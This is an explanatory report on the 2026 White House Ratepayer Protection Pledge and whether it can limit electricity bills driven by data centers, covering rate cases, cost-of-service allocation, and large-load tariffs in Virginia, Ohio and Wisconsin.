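# Why the July 2026 White House utility pledge cannot control electricity rates

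## What the White House asked utilities to promise, and the objection

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary promise to keep the cost of powering data centers off other people's electricity bills. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run online banking, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI), and the largest use as much electricity as a city. President Donald Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Seven technology companies signed it at the White House on March 4: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. On July 23, at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Washington, Trump announced that electric utilities, data center developers and 23 state governors had also signed.

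Trump said of the pledge that "electricity bills for American families will actually come down." He argued that companies that build their own power plants will have electricity left over to put into the grid. Boak and Daly (2026), who reported the remarks for the Associated Press in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, described the pledge as nonbinding and cited a forecast by the consultancy ICF that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030.

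Before the event, Renshaw and Kearney (2026) broke the news of the plan for Reuters on July 13 in *White House to Rally Utilities, Data Centers for AI Power Cost Pledge*, and questioned whether it would produce concrete commitments or stay largely symbolic. A day later, The Next Web's *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* (2026) objected that utilities and state regulators, not technology companies, set the rates households pay, and that a pledge signed by others does not bind those regulators.

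### What goes into a bill

A utility is a company or public body that delivers electricity to customers in its territory, usually as a monopoly. Most Americans buy from an investor-owned utility such as Duke Energy. Others buy from a city or other public system, or from a cooperative owned by its customers. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for electricity, including bakeries, steelworks and data centers. Although the pledge's name refers to ratepayers in general, the pledge is meant to protect all of them except data centers.

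The retail rate is the price a final customer pays for electricity, mostly in cents per kilowatt-hour. The bill is that rate multiplied by use, plus any fixed monthly charge. The two can move in opposite directions. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours at 18 cents owes $162. If the rate drops by 5% and a hot summer pushes use up by 10%, the household owes about $169. People often switch between rates and bills in forecasts and speeches. ICF's 15% to 40% refers to monthly bills, whereas the federal Energy Information Administration forecasts that residential prices will rise 5.1% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027, before inflation, as Bogage, Renshaw and McLaughlin reported for Reuters.

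Most of the bill pays for generation, transmission and distribution. Generation is the cost of producing the electricity, whether the utility owns the power plants or buys from somebody who does. Transmission is the cost of carrying it long distances over high-voltage lines, and distribution is the cost of bringing it to the house through local poles, wires and transformers. A data center can add to all three costs because it may need new power plants, new long-distance lines and a new substation.

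A data center can add a lot to electricity demand because of its size, which engineers describe by the power it can draw at one moment, in megawatts. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and an American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average over the year. The White House's July 23 press release, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, mentions a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, which at full load would use about as much power as 750,000 homes. The companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. Developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty build and run facilities for other companies to use.

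### The five commitments

The March text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, is about a page long. Companies that sign it agree to five things:

1. They will "build, bring, or buy" the generation that their new demand requires and pay its full cost, using plants that are new or that otherwise add to supply. Where possible, they will also add capacity for the wider public.
2. They will pay for all the new delivery infrastructure that their data centers need, including upgrades to the wider network.
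3. They will negotiate separate rate structures with utilities and state governments, and will pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use the electricity.
4. They will hire locally and set up training programs.
5. They will coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

Local hiring doesn't affect electricity rates, and backup generators affect them mainly in emergencies. Any effect the pledge has on rates therefore depends mainly on the other commitments. Paying for new supply corresponds to the generation part of a bill, and paying for delivery to the transmission and distribution part.

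The commitment to pay for unused power addresses the risk that a data center will use less electricity than it expected. Suppose a utility builds a substation and lines for a data center that expects to need 500 megawatts, and the data center ends up using 200, or closes after six years. The utility still has to recover the cost of the equipment over decades. If the data center pays only for the electricity it uses, the utility will try to recover the rest from its remaining customers. A minimum charge, which the industry also calls take-or-pay, leaves that risk with the company that made the forecast.

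The pledge is a sensible and fairly complete description of what a data center ought to pay for, but its obligations are weak. It contains no quantities or dates, and it never defines "full cost", a phrase that utilities and their large customers spend years arguing about.

The pledge also has two goals. Companies agree to protect consumers from price hikes "due to" data centers and to lower electricity costs in the long term. A utility could meet the first goal even if bills rose steeply for other reasons, such as higher natural gas prices. Trump's statement at the EPA concerns the second, much more ambitious goal. His statement relies on surplus electricity, which the pledge mentions only in the sentence that begins "Where possible".

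### Who joined in July, and what they signed

Sources differ on the number of new signers. Boak and Daly of the AP, citing the White House, reported 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The White House reported more than 200 additions in its release. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers. These figures are roughly compatible. The AP's companies and governors add up to 210, and MeriTalk's electricity sellers presumably include the many rural cooperatives that the AP's count of 55 utilities leaves out.

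The White House's web page for the pledge, also titled *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, lists a larger number of organizations, more than 300. That count overstates the number of separate electricity sellers, because it includes American Electric Power as well as seven of its subsidiaries, and several trade associations that sell no electricity.

A better measure is how much of the country the signers serve. The White House says they deliver 80% of all power used by American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby". Its release does not explain the calculation, or say whether it counts every city-owned utility because the American Public Power Association signed "on behalf of public power". But the signers include most of the big utilities, including NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, Southern Company, and Pacific Gas & Electric. The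 pledge's reach is not really in dispute, but the 80% figure does not measure how firmly the signers are committed.

All the governors who signed are Republicans. States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) names the only three Republican governors who did not: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont. In May, DeSantis signed a state law that he says stops utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to residential and small-business customers. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, did not sign the pledge. Only Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia signed among the 13 states in PJM, the country's largest regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network and wholesale power markets from Virginia to Illinois.

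The July document that the governors signed, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), is public. It repeats the March text almost word for word and adds a one-sentence addendum, in which the governors pledge to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The pledge therefore requires little of a governor who has little power over electricity rates.

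It is less clear what the utilities signed. No utility's name appears on the governors' document, and no separate text for utilities seems to be public. The pledge's web page lists the utilities below the five commitments, but those commitments fit them badly. They suit a customer whose new demand requires new power plants and who can negotiate a separate rate structure with its utility.

The signers' statements do not settle the matter. In the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the pledge, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, described its signature as a commitment to keep energy affordable. Oklahoma Gas & Electric pointed to a tariff it had proposed to its regulators. Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes the pledge as a call for large energy users to pay,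 which places the obligation on those users rather than on the cooperatives that signed.

Several utilities said they were already doing what the pledge asks. PPL (2026), which owns utilities in Pennsylvania and Kentucky, believes that many of the principles are already in its tariffs, the published rates and terms approved by a state commission. According to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*, 25 utilities have adopted or proposed special tariffs for very large customers, and the pledge largely reflects those tariffs. Signing therefore changed little for those utilities, and regulators already know how to require what the pledge asks for.

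### The administration's case

The White House holds that the United States has to win an AI race against China, that winning takes a great deal of new generation and transmission, and that households should not pay for it. It wants the companies that want the power to pay instead. They can afford it, and Trump says they are "happy" to pay because it lets them grow.

The pledge has a reasonable economic argument behind it. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so when a large new customer pays more than the cost of serving it, other customers have less to cover. The White House lists utility deals, in states including Michigan and Mississippi, that it says will save customers billions of dollars.

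The July expansion was also a direct answer to critics. The pledge's web page acknowledges that skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, doubted that anyone could enforce the March pledge, because state regulators and the buyers and sellers of electricity determine power prices. According to the page, all of these parties have now made commitments. EPA (2026) made the same argument in its release on the event, describing the pledge as reaching everyone whose decisions determine what a family pays each month.

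Some outsiders agreed. SAFE, an energy-security group, called the expansion a meaningful step, saying that ratepayer protection works only if the parties who shape ratemaking are committed to it. The day after the March signing, Ann Rendahl, president of the state regulators' association, had welcomed Trump's effort to keep data center costs away from other customers (NARUC, 2026).

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in a critical Brookings Institution paper titled *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, still argued two weeks before the event that the March pledge and the new state tariffs together make a viable framework. They said it was up to legislatures, utility commissions and governors to turn that framework into real protection. On a generous reading, the July event was meant to recruit those officials, and it recruited 23 governors.

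### Four complaints

Critics tend to combine several complaints that should be considered separately. Some are about the document, and anyone can check them by reading it, while others are about how electricity prices are determined.

The most familiar complaint is that breaking the pledge carries no penalty. In *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*, published in *TIME*, Worland (2026) wrote that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism and is "just tinkering around the edges". Jesse Lee of Climate Power, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, called it a "pinky promise". They are right on the facts, since the text names no penalty and nobody who could impose one.

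It is less clear how much the pledge's lack of enforcement matters. Where a commission has already approved a tariff with minimum charges, a data center that refuses to pay is in breach of the tariff, whether or not the pledge can be enforced. Enforcement matters where no such tariff exists, and the signers' behavior gives reason to doubt that they will keep the pledge there. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies that signed the pledge are opposing state efforts to hold them to it, and gave a California bill as an example. The industry does not oppose every law, however. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the original version of a federal bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, and objected only after a House committee narrowed it to data centers alone. That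 bill, which is separate from the pledge despite its name, would require state regulators to consider standards for what data centers pay. *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the bill had since won a 417–3 vote.

A second complaint, made in The Next Web's *Trump’s data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts*, is that there is no compliance oversight and there are no capacity targets, timelines or milestones by which to judge a signer. This may be more damaging than the missing penalty, because embarrassment can still enforce a voluntary promise, but only if the public can tell who has broken it.

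Even a diligent monitor would struggle to tell whether a household had paid for a data center, because that requires knowing what the household's bill would have been without it. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that it is hard to separate the costs of serving data centers from those of serving everyone else.

Another objection is that the pledge addresses the wrong decision-maker. The July expansion weakened this objection but did not eliminate it. EPA's release refers to "the electric utilities that set rates", but an investor-owned utility must request its rates from a state utility commission, which makes the decision. AARP's *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*, a guide for South Carolina members of the older Americans' organization, says that the governor's signature alone cannot change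 a rate or a utility contract. Protection generally has to come from a state law, an approved rate structure, a contract or a commission order. No state commission appears on the White House's list of signers, so the web page's claim of commitments from state regulators can only refer to the governors.

Governors do have influence. Worland mentions that Indiana's governor removed the head of the state's commission after it approved a rate increase. But their influence varies by state. In Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors both attended on July 23, voters elect the commissioners.

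In Louisiana, for example, Governor Jeff Landry, Meta and the utility Entergy have all signed the pledge. Entergy wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas, and a consultant to the state's commission said the plant would mainly serve Meta's new data center and raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta deny this, and Landry has also voiced concerns. Although all three signed the pledge, the commission will decide the question by vote.

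The Next Web goes further and says that the White House "has no authority over electricity markets". That is close to true for household rates but too strong if applied to the federal government as a whole, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, which both affect household bills.

The last complaint is that some costs are outside the signers' control, even if they all keep their promises. By the time of the July event, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026, according to Latitude Media, whose analysts pointed to regional transmission lines, storm protection, and fuel and power prices. Special deals with data centers often don't affect these costs. The pledge never promised to cover expenses such as hurricane damage, so much of this is not a failure of the pledge.

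The pledge also fails to block some costs that data centers do cause. In PJM, an auction sets the price paid to power plants for being available in a future year. Data center demand has driven that price up, and every customer in the region pays it, including those in states whose governors signed. Federal rules on grid connections can also spread the cost of upgrades across all customers. The utility FirstEnergy told regulators in 2026 that existing rules may prevent a company from covering its own infrastructure costs even when it wants to. "No state can protect themselves entirely from higher market costs associated with data centers," Silverman said.

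## How states set the price households pay

An investor-owned utility requests new rates in a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the state commission examines the utility's costs and decides what the utility may charge. A major case takes about nine months from filing to decision, according to the guide *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018).

We Energies, the electric utility in Milwaukee, filed its rate proposal for 2027 and 2028 with the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin on April 1, 2026, according to its customer leaflet *Learn about our 2027-2028 rate proposal* (2026). In early November the commission granted less than the company wanted. The case is useful to follow because data centers were part of it from the start.

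### What the utility asks for

We Energies asked for increases of 4.7% in 2027 and 4.5% in 2028. An average household would pay about $13 more a month in the first year and another $8 to $9 a month in the second, according to Insight on Business' *WE Energies, WPS file rate requests*. The filing also included a plan to keep data center costs off other customers' bills, under which data centers would pay nearly $1.9 billion over the two years. Almost four months before the July event, We Energies had offered roughly the same commitment as the pledge and still asked households for more money. A utility can do both because it has many costs besides data centers.

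The pledge could make the most difference at this stage, because the utility largely decides when to file and how much to request. Most utilities file every two to five years, and some have gone more than ten years without a general rate case. A utility that wanted to honor the pledge could wait longer to file, ask for less, or propose stricter terms for data centers. Commissions can also open a rate review themselves, but they rarely do.

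### How costs become a rate

The commission has to determine the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect from all its customers in a year. The formula appears in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the state regulators' association. In plain words it is:

**revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)**

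- Operating costs are the costs of running the system, such as fuel, wages, maintenance and administration.
- Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $400 million power plant with a 40-year life adds $10 million a year.
- Taxes include income tax and other taxes, such as those on property.
- The rate base is what the utility originally paid for the plants, lines and other equipment now in service, minus the depreciation it has already charged, with some adjustments.
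- The allowed return is the percentage that the commission lets the utility earn on its rate base. It covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The commission authorizes this return but does not guarantee it, so a utility that overspends may earn less.

The average rate is the revenue requirement divided by sales. Suppose a utility has a rate base of $5 billion and an allowed return of 7%, or $350 million. Adding operating costs of $900 million, depreciation of $200 million and taxes of $150 million gives a revenue requirement of $1.6 billion. If the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the average rate is 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households often pay more than the average and factories less, because the commission also divides the total among groups of customers.

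The allowed return is one of the most contested numbers in a rate case. In the example, each percentage point adds $50 million a year, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Wisconsin Public Service, We Energies' sister company, also filed in April and asked for $132.7 million more from electric customers over two years. The commission's staff supported $24.7 million. S&P Global (2026) attributed the gap mainly to the staff's lower proposed return and to other adjustments. The pledge doesn't mention the allowed return, so a utility can sign it and still ask for a higher one.

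### Why utilities like to build

A utility generally expects to recover what it spends on fuel, but not to profit from it. Its profit comes from the rate base, which grows when it builds. Suppose the utility in the example spends $1 billion on new plants and lines. It raises half from shareholders, who earn 10%, and borrows the other half at 4%, which averages out to the 7% return. Its shareholders then earn about $50 million more a year at first, and gradually less as the equipment depreciates.

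*Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard paper by Martin and Peskoe (2025), explains that states adopted this arrangement so that utilities would expand to meet society's growing demand. The arrangement also gives utilities a strong reason to attract data centers. The Next Web puts the industry's planned capital spending at around $1.4 trillion by 2030.

Commissions can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent carelessly or charge customers for equipment that isn't in use. Wisconsin's commissioners limited the profit We Energies can make on cost overruns (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*).

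The pledge promises that data centers will pay for their own substations and lines, but it lets them either pay up front or have the utility finance the equipment and collect the money over the years. The utility has a profit motive to prefer financing, which is riskier for households. According to the NARUC manual, equipment that a customer pays for up front usually stays out of the rate base, so the utility earns no return on it. If the utility finances the equipment, its shareholders earn a return, but other customers may have to cover the remaining cost if the data center closes early.

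Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said in Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* that utilities dislike data centers generating their own power because it deprives them of profitable grid upgrades. To attract data centers, he said, utilities charge them less than the full cost of upgrades. If he is right, utilities would have to act against their own financial interest to keep the pledge, and only a commission can make them do so.

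### Old sales and new costs

Sales matter as much to the rate as costs do. A commission calculates both for a test year, 12 months chosen to represent the period when the new rates will apply. Some utilities use a past year, and others use a forecast. The choice makes little difference to sales when demand is flat, but it can determine whether rates rise or fall when data centers are arriving.

Suppose new data centers raise the example utility's costs by 10%, to $1.76 billion, and its sales by 20%, to 12 billion kilowatt-hours. The average rate should fall from 16 cents to about 14.7. But if the utility divides the new costs by the old sales, it gets 17.6 cents. At that price, it collects about $350 million a year more than its revenue requirement on its actual sales.

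In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, an opinion article in the trade publication Utility Dive, Burgess (2026) of Current Energy Group writes that some utilities are trying to "lock in" higher rates by combining lower historical sales with updated costs. Dividing the same costs by lower sales certainly gives a higher rate. How much more customers pay depends on the state, because some commissions use decoupling, which adjusts rates so that a utility collects exactly its revenue requirement.

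Basing rates on forecasts has its own risk, because a commission may count on data centers that never open. The rate will then be too low to cover the utility's costs, and the utility will soon ask for an increase. Iowa deals with this by checking afterwards. Interstate Power and Light based its 2024 rates on a future test year, so it later had to file another year's figures for review. The review was slow. The company made its first filing in December 2025, and the Iowa Utilities Commission's *Subsequent Proceeding Final Decision and Order* (2026) followed in August.

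The pledge includes no commitment on sales forecasts, although President Trump's promise of lower bills partly depends on them. Data centers can help pay for the existing grid, but households benefit only if the commission counts that revenue when it sets their rates.

Utilities also pass some costs on to customers without a rate case. They do this through riders, separate charges adjusted between cases to match the actual cost of a particular item, commonly fuel. A promise not to file a rate case would therefore not freeze bills.

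### Evidence and settlement

After a utility files for new rates, the other parties can demand its records. These parties include the commission's staff and, in most states, an official consumer advocate, who often works for the attorney general. Industrial customers and environmental groups can ask to join the case. Each party submits written testimony from its experts, the utility replies, and lawyers cross-examine the witnesses under oath.

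Members of the public can speak too, typically for three minutes or less. Wisconsin's commission heard them on September 1. Clean Economy Coalition of Wisconsin's *Clean Energy Advocates, Experts Call on PSC to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) put We Energies' request at $480 million over two years and said approval would give the company its sixth increase since 2020. Commissioners may give public comments less weight than expert testimony, but a large turnout can influence them where the law leaves them a choice.

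The utility has the advantage in a rate case because it keeps the records. Martin and Peskoe give the example of FirstEnergy, which labeled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption as legitimate costs and recovered them through rates. A federal audit, helped by an extensive sting operation, uncovered the charges that rate cases had missed.

Utilities also ask commissions to keep their contracts with data centers confidential, which makes it hard for anyone else to check whether a data center pays the full cost of serving it. The pledge doesn't require signers to publish those contracts. Publishing them voluntarily would probably help a commission more than signing the pledge does.

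Many cases never reach a full hearing because the parties settle. In the Iowa case, the utility, the state's consumer advocate and a business coalition settled eight months after the filing, and Walmart later joined the settlement. The pledge could have some influence on such talks. A data center company that has publicly promised to pay for unused power would find it awkward to oppose a minimum charge, and a utility that has signed the pledge could give up part of its request.

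The commission can still reject a settlement, and sometimes it should. *Electricity Regulation in the US* warns of "black box" settlements, which show the result but not the trade-offs behind it. Nobody outside the talks would notice if such a deal included a concession to a data center.

### The decision

State law generally requires rates to be "just and reasonable", a phrase with no numerical definition. Commissioners have to weigh customers' interest in low prices and fair terms against the utility's interest in a return for its shareholders.

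The standard protects utilities as well as customers. Training slides for consumer advocates (Regulatory Reserves Network, 2025) trace it to *Smyth v. Ames*, a Supreme Court case that entitled utilities to earn a return on their investments. In *Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the court emphasized whether rates are reasonable overall more than how regulators value a utility's property. A commission therefore could not carry out Trump's promise simply by ordering lower bills, because it has to give the utility a fair opportunity to recover its reasonable costs and earn a return.

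Wisconsin's commissioners approved smaller rate increases than We Energies and its sister company, WPS, had requested (The Daily News, *Wisconsin regulators approve lower rate hikes for We Energies and WPS*, 2026). They also lowered what We Energies customers must pay to restore service after a disconnection. *We Energies customers will see higher bills next year* (Benson and Gustafson, 2026) reports that the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, said the commissioners could have done more.

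The commission had dealt with data centers separately in April, when it approved special terms for We Energies' very large customers. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026) explained that without such terms, large data centers would receive service with no conditions specifically designed to protect existing customers from the data centers' costs. Wisconsin's Democratic governor did not sign the July pledge, but the state had adopted binding terms three months earlier.

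Once a commission approves rates, the utility publishes them in its tariff and has to charge them. It cannot raise them when its costs go up, except through a rider or another mechanism that the commission allows. It also cannot decide on its own to give some customers a discount, because state law typically forbids undue discrimination among them. Large industrial customers sometimes negotiate their own rates, but those often need the commission's approval too. A utility that wanted to cut household rates under the pledge would have to file a new tariff for the commission's approval, though the commission might well approve a simple cut without a hearing.

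A party that objects to the decision can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. Judges usually defer to a commission on the facts, and Martin and Peskoe think judges are unlikely to overturn its decision on how to divide costs. Judges do intervene when a commission exceeds its legal powers, misreads the law or runs an unfair process.

Appeals can delay a rate cut for a long time. Moritz (2026) reported in *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts* that in September 2026 Connecticut's regulator ordered lower rates at two gas companies for a second time, after the companies had appealed and fought a long legal battle. The same regulator also oversees electric utilities.

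A commission can put only limited weight on the pledge because utilities can appeal its decisions. If it cut a utility's rates because the governor had signed, without evidence about costs, the utility would have strong grounds to appeal. A commission with good evidence that a data center would pay for its own substation could act on it whether or not anyone had signed.

### What a governor can do

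Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, usually with the legislature's consent. Commissioners typically serve four to six years, so a governor who signed the pledge in July 2026 may have to wait for a vacancy. Appointing a commissioner who is skeptical of utilities' forecasts and profits could do more for households than signing the pledge.

Ten states elect their commissioners, according to Martin and Peskoe. Voters choose them in most of these states, and legislators choose them in a few, including South Carolina, whose governor signed the pledge.

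A governor can also propose laws. Straight Arrow News' *States take aim at data center electric rates* explains that most state legislatures can direct their commissions to change electricity rates. A few lawmakers have proposed cutting the profits utilities may earn. By February 20, 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Klaus and MacCarthy, and 18 would have required a separate rate class for large users.

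Unlike the pledge, a law can bind a commission, but a governor needs the legislature to pass one. In 2026, Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging regular customers for the electricity costs of large data centers. The governor signed the pledge a few months later. Missouri already had a law, SB 4. The Missouri Times' *New White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge Mirrors Missouri's Landmark SB 4* (2026), a press release, presents the pledge as proof that the state acted early.

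Governors can also seek conditions on tax breaks. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, did not sign the pledge, but he wants developers to pay the full cost of new power plants that serve their data centers. His administration is seeking a law that would limit the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to those that meet this and other standards. The state expects the exemption to cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so developers would have good reason to comply.

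Commissioners, not the governor, decide rate cases. They vote based on the evidence before them, and the rules restrict private contact with them while a case is open. A governor can still pressure them, as the removal of the head of Indiana's commission showed.

That pressure does not always favor households. Martin and Peskoe point out that an appointed commissioner may support a governor's economic plans by giving large employers cheaper power. Governors often want data centers for the jobs and tax revenue, and at the July event Trump urged attendees to win local support for them. A governor who has signed the pledge and is also competing for a data center has reason to want both protection for households and low rates for the data center.

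### City utilities and cooperatives

A city council or special board usually sets the rates for a city utility, and a board elected by its customers usually sets them for a cooperative. The process is much simpler than a rate case, and sometimes the only public step is a vote at an open meeting. State commissions generally do not regulate these utilities, although about 20 states regulate cooperatives to some extent.

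The objection that signers don't set rates is weakest for utilities whose own boards or city councils set them. A cooperative's board that signs the pledge can keep its promise by voting to make a data center pay for its own substation, without asking a commission. But this works only if the signer has power over the rates, and the trade association that signed for city utilities cannot vote on the rates a city council sets.

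Even a willing board controls only part of the bill. Many of these utilities own the local wires but few or no power plants. They buy electricity from large investor-owned utilities, federal agencies, or organizations they own jointly with neighboring utilities, often under contracts that require them to buy all of it from one supplier. If that supplier builds a plant for a data center elsewhere and spreads the cost over all its members, the local board has to pass on the increase or cut other spending.

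### States with retail competition

Customers in Illinois, Ohio, Texas, most of New England and some other places can buy electricity from competing suppliers. The local utility still delivers it and often sends the bill. Most investor-owned utilities in these states sold their power plants or moved them to separate companies, which the commission does not regulate in the same way.

In states where households can choose their electricity supplier, a rate case covers a smaller part of the bill. The rate base consists mainly of local poles, wires, transformers and meters, and the commission decides what the utility may charge for delivery but does not set the price of generation. Most households never choose a supplier and get a default service. The commission oversees this service, but the price depends on what power costs in the wholesale market.

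Ohio's utility commission, for example, can make a data center pay for the local equipment it needs. But if the data center also raises the wholesale price of power, the commission cannot remove that increase in a rate case.

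## How regulators divide the cost of serving data centers

After a commission decides how much a utility may collect, it decides how much each group of customers pays. This step, called cost allocation, sets the groups against each other because any cost one group avoids falls on the rest. Regulators call it a cost shift when one group pays a cost that another caused.

In Virginia's 2025 rate case for Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, data centers and households both wanted the utility to collect less in total. The Data Center Coalition's expert recommended a shareholder return of 8.9%, less than the state's consumer advocate proposed, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025). The commission allowed 9.8%. Once the total was fixed, the two groups' interests conflicted, because a smaller share for data centers meant a larger one for other customers.

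### The cost-of-service study

The main evidence on how to divide costs is a cost-of-service study, which estimates the utility's cost of serving each customer class, such as residential, commercial or industrial. Analysts first sort the utility's costs by function into generation, transmission, distribution, and customer service such as billing.

They then identify what drives each cost. Fuel costs rise with the kilowatt-hours customers use. A meter costs about the same in a busy house as in an empty one, so the total cost of meters depends on the number of customers. A substation has to be large enough for the busiest hour of the year, so its cost depends on peak demand. Finally, the analysts divide each cost among the classes according to each class's share of the driver, so a class responsible for 30% of the peak pays 30% of the cost of substations.

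Households usually pay the highest rates for a fair reason. Martin and Peskoe explain that a utility has to spread the cost of a large local network over the small amount of electricity each house uses. A factory takes power at higher voltage and needs less of that network. So does a large data center, which has little use for the poles on a residential street.

The cost of power plants is harder to divide. A utility needs enough plants to meet demand in the busiest hour, which supports dividing the cost by peak demand. But it also pays extra for plants that are cheap to run, because customers need electricity all year, and that supports dividing some of the cost by kilowatt-hours. Data centers run day and night, so their share of the year's electricity is larger than their share of the peak, and they generally pay more under a method that counts energy use.

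Virginia's "average and excess" method divides part of the cost by each class's average use and the rest by how far the class's peak rises above that average. In the Dominion case, the commission ordered the company to develop alternatives, including one that uses each class's demand at the system's peak in six or more months. Data centers draw nearly as much power in April as in July, so counting more months would tend to raise their share of the cost.

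Dominion's study gave the commission reason to look again. It calculated the return that each class contributed on the equipment serving it. In 2024, the very large customers that will form a new class contributed 6.28%, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. The large customers that will stay in the old class contributed 20.75%. By this measure, the biggest users were paying less than their share, although they still covered their operating costs and some profit. The gap was wider for transmission, at 3.01% against 22.41%, but those figures are a weaker guide because Dominion sets its transmission rates by a different method from the study's.

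### A worked example

A utility might have a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts, half of it from one million households. Its fixed costs are $1 billion a year, and the commission divides them among customer groups according to their share of peak demand. Households therefore pay half, or $500 each per year. They also pay for fuel, which this example leaves out.

Developers now request 1,000 megawatts for a data center. A household's electricity bill depends on how much the utility has to build to meet that request, how the commission divides the cost among customers, and whether the data center is built.

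| What happens | Yearly fixed costs | Who pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1 billion | All customers, by peak demand | $500 |
| Data center adds $400 million | $1.4 billion | All customers, by peak demand | $583 |
| Data center adds $400 million | $1.4 billion | Data center pays all $400 million | $500 |
| Spare capacity keeps the added cost to $100 million | $1.1 billion | All customers, by peak demand | $458 |
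| Utility spends the $400 million, data center never arrives | $1.4 billion | Existing customers | $700 |
| The same, with an 85% minimum charge on the $400 million | $1.4 billion | Data center pays $340 million, existing customers the rest | $530 |

The $583 comes from ordinary averaging. Households account for 2,500 of the 6,000 megawatts of peak demand, or about 42%, so they pay $583 million of the $1.4 billion total. The data center accounts for a sixth of the peak, so it pays $233 million, although it added $400 million to the total. Households and other businesses split the remaining $167 million of that increase. Martin and Peskoe write that the easiest way for a utility to shift data center costs to the public is to follow long-standing practice.

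The same averaging helps households when the utility has spare capacity. Existing customers cost the utility $200,000 a year for each megawatt of peak demand. Household bills fall if the data center costs less than that per megawatt, or $200 million a year in all, and rise if it costs more. Much of the public argument about data centers and electricity bills is about whether serving a data center costs a utility more or less per megawatt than serving its existing customers.

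The industry calls the $700 case stranded investment, and it is plausible. Klaus and MacCarthy report that Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimates that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 may never materialize. A minimum charge removes most of that risk, but it doesn't address the $583 case, in which the data center opens on time and uses all the power it reserved.

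A data center can also reduce its share of the cost by running its own generators during the busiest hour. If it drew only 500 megawatts from the grid in that hour, each household would pay $636 under averaging. Martin and Peskoe object because utilities build for the data center's full demand anyway. If the utility could count on the reduction and built less, everyone would save money.

### Large-load tariffs

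Virginia's order of November 25, 2025 gave Dominion a large-load tariff, a special tariff for very large customers, called GS-5, which takes effect in January 2027. Ohio's utility commission acted earlier, announcing on July 9, 2025 that it had ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create a tariff for data centers, based on a settlement with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). Walmart, which had signed the settlement, later filed the full order with Florida's commission (Walmart, 2025).

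| Term | Virginia | Ohio | Matching commitment in the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | New class for very large, steady users | New tariff for data centers | Negotiate separate rate structures |
| Size threshold | 25 MW, with average use at least 75% of peak | New data center demand above 25 MW | None |
| Minimum charge | 85% of reserved transmission and distribution, 60% of generation | Up to 85% of reserved capacity, for delivery | Pay for power and equipment whether or not they use it |
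| Contract length | 14 years, including up to 4 to reach full demand | Up to 4 years to reach full demand, then 8 more | None |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, less with good credit | Half of the minimum charges, for customers with weaker credit | None |
| Exit fee | All minimum charges left on the contract | Three years of minimum charges, available five years after reaching full demand | None |

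The size threshold determines who has to accept the other terms. Virginia's class covers customers in any industry, but few besides data centers use so much power so steadily. Ohio named data centers specifically, and it counts the new facilities of related companies together so that a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting up a project.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft opposed Ohio's terms. With cryptocurrency miners, power suppliers and a manufacturers' group, they backed a rival settlement with a 50-megawatt threshold. It would have covered all industries, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that transmission capacity was short. They argued that singling out data centers was illegal discrimination. FERC had given this argument some support in August 2024, when it rejected a special class for cryptocurrency miners because the utility hadn't shown that miners were riskier than other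 customers of the same size.

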